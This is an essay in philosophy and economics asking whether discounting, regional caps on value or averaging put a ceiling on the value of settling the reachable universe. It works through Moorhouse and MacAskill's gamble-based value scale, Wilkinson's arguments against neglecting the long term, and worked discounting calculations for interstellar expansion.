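# Does discounting, regional limits or averaging put a ceiling on the value of the future?

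## Linear value, bounded value and the scale of the reachable universe

A theory of value ranks possible futures from worse to better, and usually measures how much better one is than another. On a linear theory, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to a given good use, so a billion planets of equally happy lives are a billion times as good as one. The standard example is total utilitarianism, on which the value of a world is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a bounded theory, there is a fixed value that no possible world exceeds, however large. The two kinds of theory can give very different results when the futures being compared include the settlement of other stars.

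*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates the difference with a choice between two prospects. The first is a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. There is no war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little, but this society never spreads beyond the solar system. The second is a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and human extinction otherwise. On a linear theory, a near-best future is one in which our descendants have settled almost all of the roughly 10²² stars they can reach.

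Suppose that every settled star supports a society exactly as good as the common-sense utopia. On a linear theory, the settled universe is then 10²² times as good as the common-sense utopia, and a one-in-100,000 chance of it is worth 10¹⁷ common-sense utopias. The gamble would still be better than the guaranteed utopia at odds of one in 10²¹. A bounded theory can reverse the ranking. If the common-sense utopia already has 80% of the value of the best achievable future, a figure that Moorhouse and MacAskill use for illustration, then the guaranteed utopia is 80,000 times as good as the gamble, and the gamble would be better only if its chance of success were above 80%. They admit that the linear ranking looks bizarre, but conclude that the theories that avoid it have serious problems too, so they don't treat the intuition in favour of the guaranteed utopia as decisive.

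### How gambles fix a scale of value

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define "ten times as good". They consider only theories that can rank every pair of prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The ranking must also obey the other axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. It must be transitive, it must not jump suddenly when probabilities shift slightly, and the order of two prospects must stay the same when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportion. Any such ranking corresponds to a value function v, which is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

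They put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. "Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. To find the value of some other future F, one looks for the probability p at which F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. That probability is the value of F:

v(F) = p, when F for certain is as good as (best feasible future with chance p, extinction with chance 1 − p).

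A future is half as valuable as the best one if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best one and extinction.

On this scale, anyone who accepts the axioms and ranks the sure common-sense utopia above the gamble thereby values the settled universe at less than 10²² times the utopia. Someone who instead uses total welfare as the measure and attributes the preference to caution about risk ends up with the same flattened value function on this scale. Probability always counts in proportion, on bounded and unbounded theories alike, so raising the chance of the best future from 10% to 20% adds exactly as much value as raising it from 45% to 55%.

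The scale measures how good prospects are, not what anyone ought to do. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), which reprints the essay with its notes, points out that a linear theory of value could be combined with a rule against taking wild gambles. The notes also concede that the first axiom, that every pair of prospects has a ranking, is a very substantive assumption.

In the table where the bounded theories give the common-sense utopia a value of 0.8, the unbounded theory gives it an illustrative value of 0.0001. That figure can only stand for "very small". Taken literally, it would make the sure utopia ten times better than the 0.001% gamble, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill say that linear theories rank the gamble higher. The count of stars gives a value nearer 10⁻²².

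### How much there is to reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) uses standard cosmology to put that distance at 16.5 billion light years, and calls everything within it the affectable universe. This region holds fewer than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe. Ord calculates that it contains 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the counts are uncertain, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005) had earlier estimated that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, near the bottom of that range. The round figure of 10²² could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which matters little to any comparison here.

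The number of stars a civilisation can reach depends heavily on the speed of its ships. If they average a tenth of the speed of light, it can cover a tenth of the distance and so a thousandth of the volume, which leaves it about 10¹⁹ stars. Delay matters less. Ord calculates that about three galaxies move out of reach each year, which is one part in five billion of the total. These figures assume the leading cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If it didn't, there might be no finite limit on the number of galaxies a civilisation could visit, though Ord suspects that the decay of matter and rival civilisations would still keep its resources finite.

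A limit on resources differs from a limit on value. Even if value grows in proportion to resources without any upper bound, there is a best attainable future, because we can reach only finitely many stars. The affectable universe is also only part of a larger universe, which may be infinite.

Advanced AI makes settlement on this scale a practical question. Ord notes that voyages between groups of galaxies would last millions of years and would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans; machines that repair and copy themselves would be better suited to the journey. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), a paper on why no such probes seem to have filled our galaxy already, links renewed interest in them to progress in AI, 3D printing and commercial spaceflight. It cites a 2022 argument by Ellery that they are now "imminent", although nobody has built one. Moorhouse and MacAskill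 claim, more conditionally, that if AI sets off an explosive expansion of industry, settlement beyond the solar system could begin within years or decades. They add that the first wave of settlers may capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, which would make early decisions about settlement hard to undo.

### Three properties that often run together

People who call a theory "bounded" may have any of three things in mind.

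A theory is *bounded in principle* if no possible world, however large, exceeds some fixed value. It is *saturating within reach* if a small share of the resources a civilisation could obtain is enough for most of the attainable value. It is *linear at the margin* if every change we could make counts in proportion to its size, whether or not the theory has a ceiling. These changes must include everything humanity and its descendants could do, because any smooth value function is approximately linear over a change as small as one donor adding one life.

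Some invented formulas help to distinguish these. Let n be the number of solar systems that reach the standard of the common-sense utopia, and take 10²² as the most that anyone could settle. Under the formula n/(n + K), value has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of that when n = K. The table shows the value of smaller civilisations as a share of the value of full settlement.

| Value of n solar systems | One solar system | One galaxy | Half the stars | Bounded in principle? | Saturating within reach? | Linear at the margin? |
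|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50% | no | no | yes |
| n/(n + 10³⁰) | 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50% | yes | no | yes |
| n/(n + 10²²) | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 67% | yes | no | no |
| n/(n + ¼) | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | yes | yes | no |
| log₁₀(1 + n) | 1.4% | 53% | 99% | no | yes | no |

With K at 10³⁰, settling the entire affectable universe gets only a hundred-millionth of the way to the ceiling. The last star adds almost as much value as the first, with a difference of about two parts in a hundred million. This theory favours the 0.001% gamble over the common-sense utopia by the same seventeen orders of magnitude as the plain linear theory, so its ceiling does not accommodate the intuition that makes bounded theories attractive. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that an extremely high bound makes a theory linear in practice, and a large background population (all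 the beings our choice does not affect) can have a similar effect.

When K is 10²², the ceiling noticeably reduces the value of additional stars, but only at very large scales. The last star adds a quarter as much value as the first, but one galaxy is still worth almost nothing compared with the whole reachable universe. The common-sense utopia reaches 80% of the total value only if K is very small, such as a quarter of a solar system.

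The logarithmic function in the bottom row has no ceiling. Value rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in size, yet a single galaxy out of 20 billion secures more than half of the attainable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such theories aside because they have almost all the difficulties of bounded theories as well as the main difficulty of unbounded ones. Even so, under such theories value can saturate within the reachable universe without being bounded in principle.

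The table omits theories that are both linear at the margin and saturating within reach, because no theory can be both. If value is proportional to the number of stars, a small share of the stars brings only a small share of the value. A theory with a ceiling in principle can still be either linear at the margin or saturating within reach. Knowing that a theory is bounded therefore tells us almost nothing about how it ranks the sure utopia and the gamble. We also need to know where the ceiling lies relative to 10²² stars.

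### Demanding and undemanding theories

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one. A theory is *fussy*, or demanding, to the extent that mostly great futures are unlikely if humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. "Very unlikely" here roughly means a chance below 1%. On an *easygoing*, or undemanding, theory, a wide range of futures would be mostly great.

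On a linear theory, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of the attainable value, assuming that the other galaxies would not otherwise be used for extremely good ends. On the K = ¼ theory, the same society would miss less than a trillionth of the attainable value. So whether a good future confined to one galaxy is close to the best possible or an almost total loss depends on how value increases with scale. To close the gap on the linear theory, the society would have to make the lives supported by each star billions of times better.

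Linear theories are demanding about quality too. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of a given stock of matter and energy are probably far better than nearly all others, in which case a civilisation could fill every reachable star system with happy people and still miss most of the value. The evidence for this is thin. It consists of analogies with skewed quantities such as wealth and city size, testimony about moments of ecstasy, and a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. If they are right, a ceiling on value that is reached early relaxes the demands for both quantity and quality, because a civilisation that uses its resources inefficiently can make up the shortfall by using more of them. A theory with such a ceiling can still be demanding if it counts suffering separately from happiness, because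 it may require an amount of happiness that is easy to reach but a limit on suffering that is nearly impossible to meet.

### Why depart from linear value, and how

One reason philosophers turn away from linear theories is *fanaticism*, the preference for a tiny chance of an enormous good over the certainty of a very large one. Every theory that is unbounded on the scale used to evaluate gambles leads to it, because for any chance above zero, some possible world is good enough to make the gamble better than the certain good.

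The *problem of infinite totals* arises if the universe contains infinitely many good lives, as it may if space has no end. Total welfare could then be infinite whatever anyone does, and a theory that compares only totals could not rank one action above another.

Three changes to a linear theory might put a ceiling on the value of the future. Discounting gives later welfare less weight, for instance a weight of e^(−δt) for welfare t years from now, where δ is the yearly discount rate. Regional limits cap the value that can accumulate in the universe as a whole, in our part of it, or in each of the parts that cannot affect one another. Averaging replaces total welfare with welfare per being, so adding a second galaxy of equally happy people makes the world no better. Discounting still adds up welfare but no longer weights all dates equally. Regional limits and averaging give up some or all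 of separability, the principle that the ranking of two options does not depend on beings whom neither option affects.

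## The case for counting every time and place equally

The argument for linear value starts from impartiality. If a happy life matters as much in one century or galaxy as in any other, and the worth of a society does not depend on unrelated societies elsewhere, then the value of a world is the sum of the value of its parts. Two copies of a good society are then worth twice as much as one. Anyone who thinks value has a ceiling has to reject some part of this argument.

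### Why the date of a life should not matter

In *The Methods of Ethics*, a classic Victorian treatise on utilitarianism, Sidgwick (1907) began by applying impartiality over time within a single life. His principle of prudence was that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". A person may prefer a present good because it is more certain, or care more about a week ten years away because they will be better able to enjoy it, but they should not prefer one moment to another merely because it comes first. Sidgwick then extended this impartiality from the moments of one life to everyone's lives. From "the point of view of the Universe", one person's good is no more important than the equal good of another, and "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He again made an exception for uncertainty, since we know less about how our acts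 will affect later people, or whether those people will exist.

In a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, the Cambridge mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". He attributed the practice to weakness of imagination, though he included a discount rate in some of his calculations.

Sidgwick thought his principle self-evident, and Ramsey stated his view in half a sentence. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, did more to explain why discounting seems reasonable when it isn't. Distance in time roughly correlates with things that do matter. For example, remote effects are harder to predict, and later people may be richer than we are. Parfit proposed counting those things directly. If engineers doubt that buried nuclear waste will leak in 300 years, they should use their estimate of the chance of a leak, and there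 is no reason to expect that chance to fall by a fixed percentage each year.

Nobody proposes to discount harms by a fixed percentage per kilometre, even though distance in space also correlates with things that matter. At 1% per kilometre, suffering 2,000 kilometres away would count for about one 500-millionth as much as the same suffering next door. A discount rate of 1% a year has the same effect over 2,000 years. In a 1992 paper against discounting, Tyler Cowen and Parfit asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At 1% a year, Cleopatra's welfare would have counted about 800 million times as much as the reader's.

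Anyone who discounts value over time but not over distance has to name a morally relevant difference between the two. Most moral philosophers think there isn't one. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports broad agreement among them that the rate of pure time preference should be zero, but suggests that they may have neglected our reasons to be partial to people closer to us.

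Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, gives a further argument, which he credits to Cowen, based on a principle he calls Same-Person Pareto: if exactly the same people exist in two outcomes, and everyone is at least as well off in the first, then the first is at least as good. Suppose two worlds contain the same people with the same welfare, but Alice lives in the twentieth century in the first and in the thirtieth in the second. Same-Person Pareto implies that the two worlds are equally good, but someone with a positive rate of pure time preference has to call the second worse.

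### From impartiality to a sum

Averaging welfare is as impartial as adding it up, so the argument for a sum needs separability as well as impartiality. The early writers mostly assumed separability. Sidgwick treated the universal good as a mathematical whole made up of the goods of individuals. One of Ramsey's simplifying assumptions was that we can calculate enjoyments at different times independently and add them up.

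Jeff McMahan in 1981 and Parfit in 1984 gave the standard example against averaging. A couple are deciding whether to have a child who would be happy and would not affect anyone else's welfare. If what matters is average welfare across all of history, they first have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd. They have to because a child with a good life would raise the average if the Egyptians were miserable but might lower it if they were blissful. Wilkinson applies the same objection to distant galaxies, which our choices affect as little as they affect ancient Egypt.

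Egalitarians have a reason to resist separability, since they think the importance of helping someone can depend on how well other people are doing. This is plausible within a society, but much less so between populations that are millions of light years apart and never interact. An argument about copying whole societies across the universe requires separability only between such isolated populations.

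Wilkinson, following a proof by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, derives a sum as follows.

1. Let A ⊕ B be a world that contains everything of moral significance in A and everything of moral significance in B, with the two parts isolated from each other.
2. By separability, A ⊕ C is at least as good as B ⊕ C exactly when A is at least as good as B. What A contributes therefore does not depend on what else exists.
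3. By impartiality, only the number of people at each level of welfare matters. It makes no difference who they are, or when and where they live.
4. Combining worlds therefore works like addition: V(A ⊕ B) = V(A) + V(B), with the empty world at zero.
5. If we split a world into its individual lives, its value is u(w₁) + u(w₂) + … + u(wₙ), where wᵢ is the welfare of person i.
6. If a world contains only one person, it is better when that person has more welfare. (Wilkinson calls this Solipsist's Pareto.) So u rises with welfare.

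Copying a world then doubles its value, since V(A ⊕ A) = 2V(A), and a thousand copies have a thousand times the value. The proof doesn't establish whether an extra life ever makes a world better, so a linear theory also requires the premise that a good enough society is better than nothing. The values don't have to be ordinary numbers, and they could be arranged so that no quantity of a lesser good adds up to a greater one.

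A larger gap between this result and linear value is that a sum ranks worlds but not gambles between them. If n is the number of flourishing solar systems, then n and n/(n + 1) rank all worlds in the same order, but if gambles define "twice as good", only the second formula puts a ceiling on value. To rule out the second formula, the linear theorist has to apply separability to gambles too.

Suppose we can have either one flourishing solar system for certain or a 50% chance of three and otherwise none. If nothing else exists, the formula n/(n + 1) gives the certain option a value of 0.5 and the gamble 0.375. Now suppose that a hundred flourishing solar systems already exist beyond our reach. The certain option is then worth 0.99020 and the gamble 0.99024, so the gamble is better. If the value of the whole universe is capped, distant galaxies and ancient Egyptians can again affect what we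 should choose, at least when we have to take risks.

### Which premise each rival gives up

The table sorts the main rivals to linear value by the premises they keep. "Same ranking for every agent" is the part of impartiality that philosophers call agent-neutrality.

| View | Impartial over time? | Impartial over place? | Same ranking for every agent? | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of welfare | yes | yes | yes | yes |
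| Sum discounted at a constant rate | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Average welfare | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cap on the value of the whole universe | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cap on the value of each isolated region | yes | no | yes | only between regions |
| Cap on the difference an agent makes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Discounting keeps separability because each life's weight depends only on its date. If the discount rate is constant, people in different centuries also rank any two worlds the same way, because one generation's weights are another's multiplied by a single number.

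If each region's value is capped, a happy life adds more value in an empty region than in a crowded one, so moving someone between them changes the value of the world. Total value is still the sum of the regions' values, so it can grow without limit if the number of regions can.

A cap on the difference an agent makes excludes everything the agent does not affect, including the Egyptians. But agents who have already done different amounts of good will be at different distances from their caps. Two of them can then disagree about which of two gambles is better, even if they agree about all the facts and about how good every life is.

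### What it costs to neglect the future

Wilkinson examines how much of this a critic of longtermism must reject. He uses the term for, roughly, the view that in at least some of the most important decisions we face today, the best option depends on what is best for the long-term future. He focuses on critics who reject this view on moral grounds alone, however large the future may be and however well placed we are to improve it.

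Wilkinson compares two outcomes. In the *Great Present*, everyone alive now has a great life and a much larger number of future people have lives that are merely okay. In the *Great Future*, the people alive now have okay lives and the future people have great ones. The future people are different individuals in the two outcomes, because any policy with such large effects also changes who meets whom and when they conceive. He then adds risk by comparing a sure benefit to everyone alive now with a gamble that has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of improving the future.

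A critic who makes a denial in the left column of the table below has to give up at least one of the principles to its right.

| What the critic denies | Principles that cannot all be true if the critic is right |
|---|---|
| A Great Future can be better than a Great Present | An outcome with more total welfare, higher average welfare and less inequality is better |
| The same | Only welfare levels matter, not identities (Anonymity); Same-Person Pareto; "at least as good as" is transitive |
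| The same | Any two outcomes with equal numbers of people are comparable; Same-Person Pareto; transitivity |
| The gamble can be better than the sure benefit | A Great Future can be better than a Great Present; transitivity; a large enough improvement in the prize can make up for a tiny loss of probability |
| The same | A Great Future can be better than a Great Present; transitivity; if the same people exist whatever happens, an option with better prospects for each of them is better; a person's prospects are better when their expected welfare is higher |
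| The same | Separability for gambles; Anonymity; Solipsist's Pareto; stochastic dominance |

The result in the second row follows in a few steps. Suppose there are one present person and two future people, and a great life counts as 1 and an okay life as 0. The Great Present is (1, 0, 0) and the Great Future is (0, 1, 1). Anonymity implies that the Great Future is exactly as good as a world that contains the same three people as the Great Present, with welfare (1, 1, 0). That world is better than the Great Present for one person and worse for nobody, so it is better overall. The Great Future is therefore also better than the Great Present, by transitivity.

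A critic who favours present people will probably reject Anonymity, so the argument in the third row does not use it. It starts by supposing that a Great Future is never better than a Great Present. Wilkinson constructs three outcomes, each of which shares just one person with each of the others, and treats the shared person as the "present" one in each comparison. Same-Person Pareto allows this because it makes dates irrelevant. Each outcome is then at least as good as the next, and the third is at least as good as the first, so all three are equally good. Improving one life in one of them makes it better than the other two, which contradicts the supposition. The critic can still avoid this contradiction by denying that outcomes with different future people are comparable. Wilkinson considers that a serious drawback, but it is a natural position for someone who thinks that an outcome can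 be worse only if it is worse for somebody.

None of the first three results specifically supports linear value. For instance, someone who cares only about average welfare can accept the principle in the first row. Discounting does not even amount to the denial that Wilkinson attacks. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now has about 1/22,000 of the weight of a life today, so a large enough population then would still outweigh everyone alive now.

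The results about gambles do bear on ceilings. In the fourth row, Wilkinson starts from a certain Great Future and lowers its probability in tiny steps, each time improving the future people's lives enough to make the new gamble better than the last. Enough steps bring the probability down to 1 in 1,000. To stop the sequence, the critic has to accept what Wilkinson calls Timidity, the view that at some point no improvement in the prize can make up for a tiny loss of probability. Every theory with a ceiling on the gamble scale implies Timidity at some point. If a quarter of a solar system is enough for half of all possible value, then once a civilisation has settled one galaxy, nothing it could gain would justify a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction.

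The problem in the fifth row concerns each future person's own prospects. Suppose we can give each of them either a great life for certain or a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fantastic life and otherwise an okay one. If a fantastic life exceeds a great one by more than 999 times as much as a great life exceeds an okay one, the gamble gives each person higher expected welfare, so it is hard to say that the gamble is worse overall. Like the argument about Timidity, this one assumes that a single life can be almost arbitrarily good, which a critic could deny.

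The last row assumes only that great lives are better than okay ones, not that lives can be arbitrarily good. Stochastic dominance is the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Suppose that future people outnumber the m present people by at least 1,001 to one. Wilkinson adds the same independent background to both options, with an uncertain value whose spread is over a million times m. The sure benefit shifts the whole range of possible totals up by m units, where a unit is the difference between a great life and an okay one. The gamble shifts a thousandth of the probability up by at least 1,001m units. Because the background is so spread out, the gamble has a slightly better chance of passing every threshold. The gamble is therefore better with the background, by stochastic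 dominance, and also better without it, by separability.

One ceiling fails this test even though it passes when the size of the background is fixed. Under the formula 1 − e^(−S/K), where S is total welfare and can be negative, a fixed background scales every difference in value by the same factor, so it never changes a ranking. But with a background as uncertain as Wilkinson's, small chances of enormous losses can make the expected value of every option minus infinity, and the formula no longer ranks them. A defender of this ceiling could reply that separability should hold only for less extreme backgrounds, but would have to explain which backgrounds are too extreme and why.

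### Do possible people count?

In *Utilitarianism* (John Q, 2026), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the economist John Quiggin blames Sidgwick for the idea that we should count possible people. Sidgwick held that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average falls. Quiggin replies that earlier utilitarians such as Bentham and Mill supported limits on population. They counted existing people and the children who would be born, but not hypothetical extra people who might raise the total happiness. In his view, Sidgwick asserted the change without really arguing for it.

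If Quiggin is right, a second galaxy full of happy people may add nothing, so we can't infer that copying a galaxy doubles the value. The philosopher Chris Bertram objected in the comments that no clear line separates children who will actually be born from hypothetical ones, because our policies help to determine who is born. Quiggin replied that a couple deciding whether to have a child should compare how happy the family would be with the child and without it. When they consider having the child, its happiness counts as much as everyone else's, but when they consider not having it, they need not give any weight to a child who will never exist.

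That reply answers Bertram's point about identity, since each option counts only the people who exist in it. It also does not affect most of Wilkinson's results, because they hold when both outcomes contain the same number of people. To extend them to larger populations, Wilkinson mostly needs one more premise: if a change already benefits other people, adding one extremely well-off person does not make it worse than no change. This premise is weaker than the claim that extra people make the world better.

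The conflict with separability is harder to avoid. Suppose that adding a child with welfare 50 leaves the world exactly as good as it was. A world with one person at 60 is better than a world with one person at 50, so by separability, adding a child at 60 is better than adding a child at 50. By transitivity, adding a child at 60 is also better than adding nobody. So adding a happy person cannot always be neutral. Quiggin would have to give up separability or say that worlds with and without the extra child are not comparable.

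John Q might accept that drawback. He replied to Bertram that the search for an ethical theory with sound axioms and unlimited scope is doomed, and he prefers utilitarianism as a guide to public policy for a particular community. Bertram considers it ad hoc to restrict a theory's scope just to avoid its absurd conclusions, although he thinks those conclusions are a reason to reject utilitarianism altogether. The restriction also leaves out the decisions with the largest stakes, because settling other stars would determine which communities ever exist.

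## When discounting the future puts a ceiling on total value

Let F(t) be the flow of value t years from now, meaning the undiscounted value per year at that date. Let D(t) be the discount function, the weight that welfare has at that date, which starts at 1 and falls as t grows. The total value of the future is then

V = ∫₀^∞ D(t) F(t) dt.

Under exponential discounting, the rate of pure time preference δ is constant, and welfare at time t has weight D(t) = e^(−δt). If δ is 1% a year, the weight halves every 69 years. The results below follow from these definitions by ordinary calculus, and those without a named author are not published findings.

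### A ceiling also needs a limit on flow

Whether the total is finite depends on how the flow grows as well as on how the weights fall.

| Flow of value | Total, discounted at rate δ |
|---|---|
| Constant: F | F/δ |
| Growing with the cube of time: kt³ | 6k/δ⁴ |
| Growing exponentially, at a rate g below δ: F₀e^(gt) | F₀/(δ − g) |
| Growing exponentially, at δ or faster | no finite total |

If the flow is constant and δ is 0.1% a year, the whole future is worth a thousand years at the present flow. The cubic case describes the settlement of space. Ships that spread in every direction at a constant speed fill a sphere whose volume is proportional to t³. If stars are evenly spaced and each yields the same value per year, the flow is kt³, where k depends on the speed of the ships, the density of stars and the annual value per star. Halving the discount rate then makes the total sixteen times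 as large, but the total is finite at any rate above zero.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) uses the same cubic pattern to compare efforts to improve the far future with efforts to help people now. He notes that it ignores the expansion of space and the thinning of usable matter and energy, which become important over billions of years. Both would lower the later flow of value, so neither can make a finite total infinite.

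Exponential growth in the flow of value could outpace discounting. If the flow grows by 2% a year and the discount weights fall by 1%, the weighted flow keeps growing and the total has no limit. Economists routinely assume that consumption grows exponentially, but Tarsney points out that they don't usually assume this about welfare. They assume that each extra unit of consumption adds less to a person's welfare than the one before, and often that the total it can add is bounded. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman 2011), for instance, uses a utility function of −1/C, apart from a constant, where C is a person's consumption. Under this function, doubling a person's consumption once provides half the utility gain that unlimited growth could bring them.

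Discounting puts a ceiling on total value in principle only if the flow of value at each date t has a limit M(t) that it could not exceed in any possible world, and the integral of D(t)M(t) is finite, where D(t) is the discount factor. The limit M(t) does not come from discounting. It has to come from limits on how many beings there could be at each date and how good their lives could be.

The limit fails if space is infinite and full of life. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, observe that the influential inflationary account of the early universe implies infinitely many near-perfect copies of anything that happens here. In that case, this year's flow of value may already be infinite, and the discounted total would be too, because discounting by date doesn't reduce the value of what happens far away in space.

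We can also compare endless futures without making their totals finite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend ordinary arithmetic to infinite quantities. On this method, one unit of value a year for ever adds up to an infinite number ω, and two units a year add up to 2ω. The second future is therefore twice as good as the first, without any discounting or ceiling on total value.

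### Goetz's argument against caring about expansion

Phil Goetz compared the effects of discounting and space settlement numerically in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He modelled the Milky Way as a flat disc of 100 billion stars, 50,000 light years in radius and densest at the centre. A civilisation spreads out from the centre at the speed of light and immediately gets the most value that physics allows from every star it reaches. After t years it holds about 120t² − 0.0016t³ stars. Goetz dropped the second term, a simplification that favours the future because it raises the star count. He halved the weight of value every ten years because investments roughly double in that time.

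The weighted flow is then 120t² × 2^(−t/10), which eventually shrinks towards zero because the exponential factor falls faster than t² grows. The same would happen with t³ or any other fixed power of t, so extra dimensions of space would hardly help. Goetz thinks faster thinking or better use of resources would hardly help either, because physics limits how much can happen in a given volume. He allows that the future would matter if some loophole in physics permitted exponential expansion, a suggestion he credits to Carl Shulman, or if growing knowledge could raise the value of each star exponentially for ever.

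Goetz wrote that everything after the first ten years makes up 3.3% of the total, but his formula gives 3.3% for the first ten years and 96.7% for the rest. He correctly calculated that, for a civilisation that lives and discounts a hundred times faster, only about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the value comes after ten years. Even with the correction, the distant future adds little, since 99% of the total arrives within about 120 years.

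Even so, Goetz went too far when he wrote that "we need not even consider expansion beyond our planet". In his model, settling the disc is worth about 50,000 times as much as keeping one star for ever, because light-speed ships starting from the crowded centre reach thousands of stars within a decade. His argument instead supports indifference to events more than a century or two away.

His discount rate is also open to question. He took it from the return on investments, but one commenter pointed out that investors can behave as they do without caring less about later welfare. They might value money now only because it will grow and buy more of some good in the distant future. An investor who gives welfare equal weight whenever it occurs would then make the same trades as one who halves its weight every decade.

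### How far a given rate reaches

If δ is instead only 0.1% a year, which is low for a rate of pure time preference, about 99% of the value of cubic settlement falls within the first 10,000 years. Suppose a civilisation could somehow reach all 10²² stars after 100,000 years, about the time light takes to cross the Milky Way. Each star would have a weight of e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so together they would count for about 4 × 10⁻²² of one star now.

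For the settled universe to outweigh one star now, 10²² × e^(−δT) must exceed 1, where T is the time settlement takes. The discount rate δ must therefore be below ln(10²²)/T, or about 51/T. If T is 10 billion years, the limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ a year, a rate at which welfare loses half its weight every 140 million years or so. A tenfold error in the star count would change this limit by less than 5%.

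At that threshold, the most distant stars still add very little to the total, because 99% of the value of cubic settlement comes in the first two billion years. Half of that value would come after year 10 billion only if the discount rate were below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the cubic pattern held that long.

Economists who accept pure time preference usually have much higher rates in mind. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed experts on discounting. The experts' most common answer for the rate of pure time preference was zero, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018).

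The next table applies those rates to settlement spreading out from the Sun. It assumes that ships average a tenth of the speed of light, that there is one star per 250 cubic light years (roughly the density near the Sun), and that every star yields the same value per year as soon as ships arrive. The last column compares the value of all the other stars with the value of holding the home star for ever.

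| δ per year | 99% of settlement's value has arrived after | Stars settled by then | Value of settlement, in home stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% (Goetz) | 145 years | 50 | 0.3 |
| 1.1% | 900 years | 13,000 | 75 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 years | 140,000 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 years | 17 million | 100,000 |

At any discount rate below roughly 5%, nearby stars are worth more than the home star. These figures overstate the value of settlement, since a new colony would need time to build up. If each star took a thousand years to become productive after ships arrived, the 800 in the third row would fall to about 5, and the 75 in the second row to about a thousandth. An exponential discounter can ignore other galaxies, but whether nearby stars are worth settling depends on the discount rate and on how quickly a civilisation can make use of them.

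### More resources still count in full

Doubling the flow at every date doubles V, whatever the discount rate. If one flourishing solar system that exists today is worth F/δ, a world that begins with 10²² of them is worth 10²² times as much. Discounting therefore doesn't limit how much value a larger population today could add, though something else may limit the population's size.

For this reason discounting does not remove fanaticism. However good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of a large enough population in the present would be better. Discounting only excludes gambles whose payoffs come too late. On the assumptions of the last table, and at a discount rate of 0.5% a year, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is worth more than a hundred times as much as a 0.001% chance of settling the stars with extinction otherwise. At 0.1% the two are about equal, and at 0.05% the gamble is better.

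Discounting can also put most of the attainable value within reach of a civilisation that uses only a tiny share of the attainable resources, while still requiring far more than one solar system. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, 99% of the value of settlement arrives by the time the civilisation has 17 million stars, out of the 10¹⁹ or so that ships at a tenth of the speed of light could eventually reach. A perfect society that never left the solar system would get only about a hundred-thousandth of the attainable value. Under the formula n/(n + ¼), by contrast, one solar system is worth 80% of the maximum, because each additional system adds less than the one before, whenever it is settled.

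Delay matters far more to someone who discounts the future than to the linear theorist. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, setting out a century later reduces the value of settlement by about a tenth. Without discounting, the loss is the few hundred galaxies, out of some 20 billion, that move out of reach in that time.

### Weights that fall more slowly

Psychologists find that hyperbolic weights, such as D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), fit people's own choices better than exponential weights do. Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly. With α at 1% a year, welfare a century away has half the weight of welfare now, and welfare 10,000 years away still has about a hundredth. These weights put no ceiling on total value even if the flow of welfare is a constant F, because the total up to year T is F × ln(1 + αT)/α, which grows without limit as T increases. If the flow grows as t³,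 the weighted flow eventually grows as t².

Steeper discount curves of the same family can give a finite total. If the weight at time t is 1/(1 + αt)^b, the total is finite for a constant flow when b is above 1 and for cubic settlement when b is above 4.

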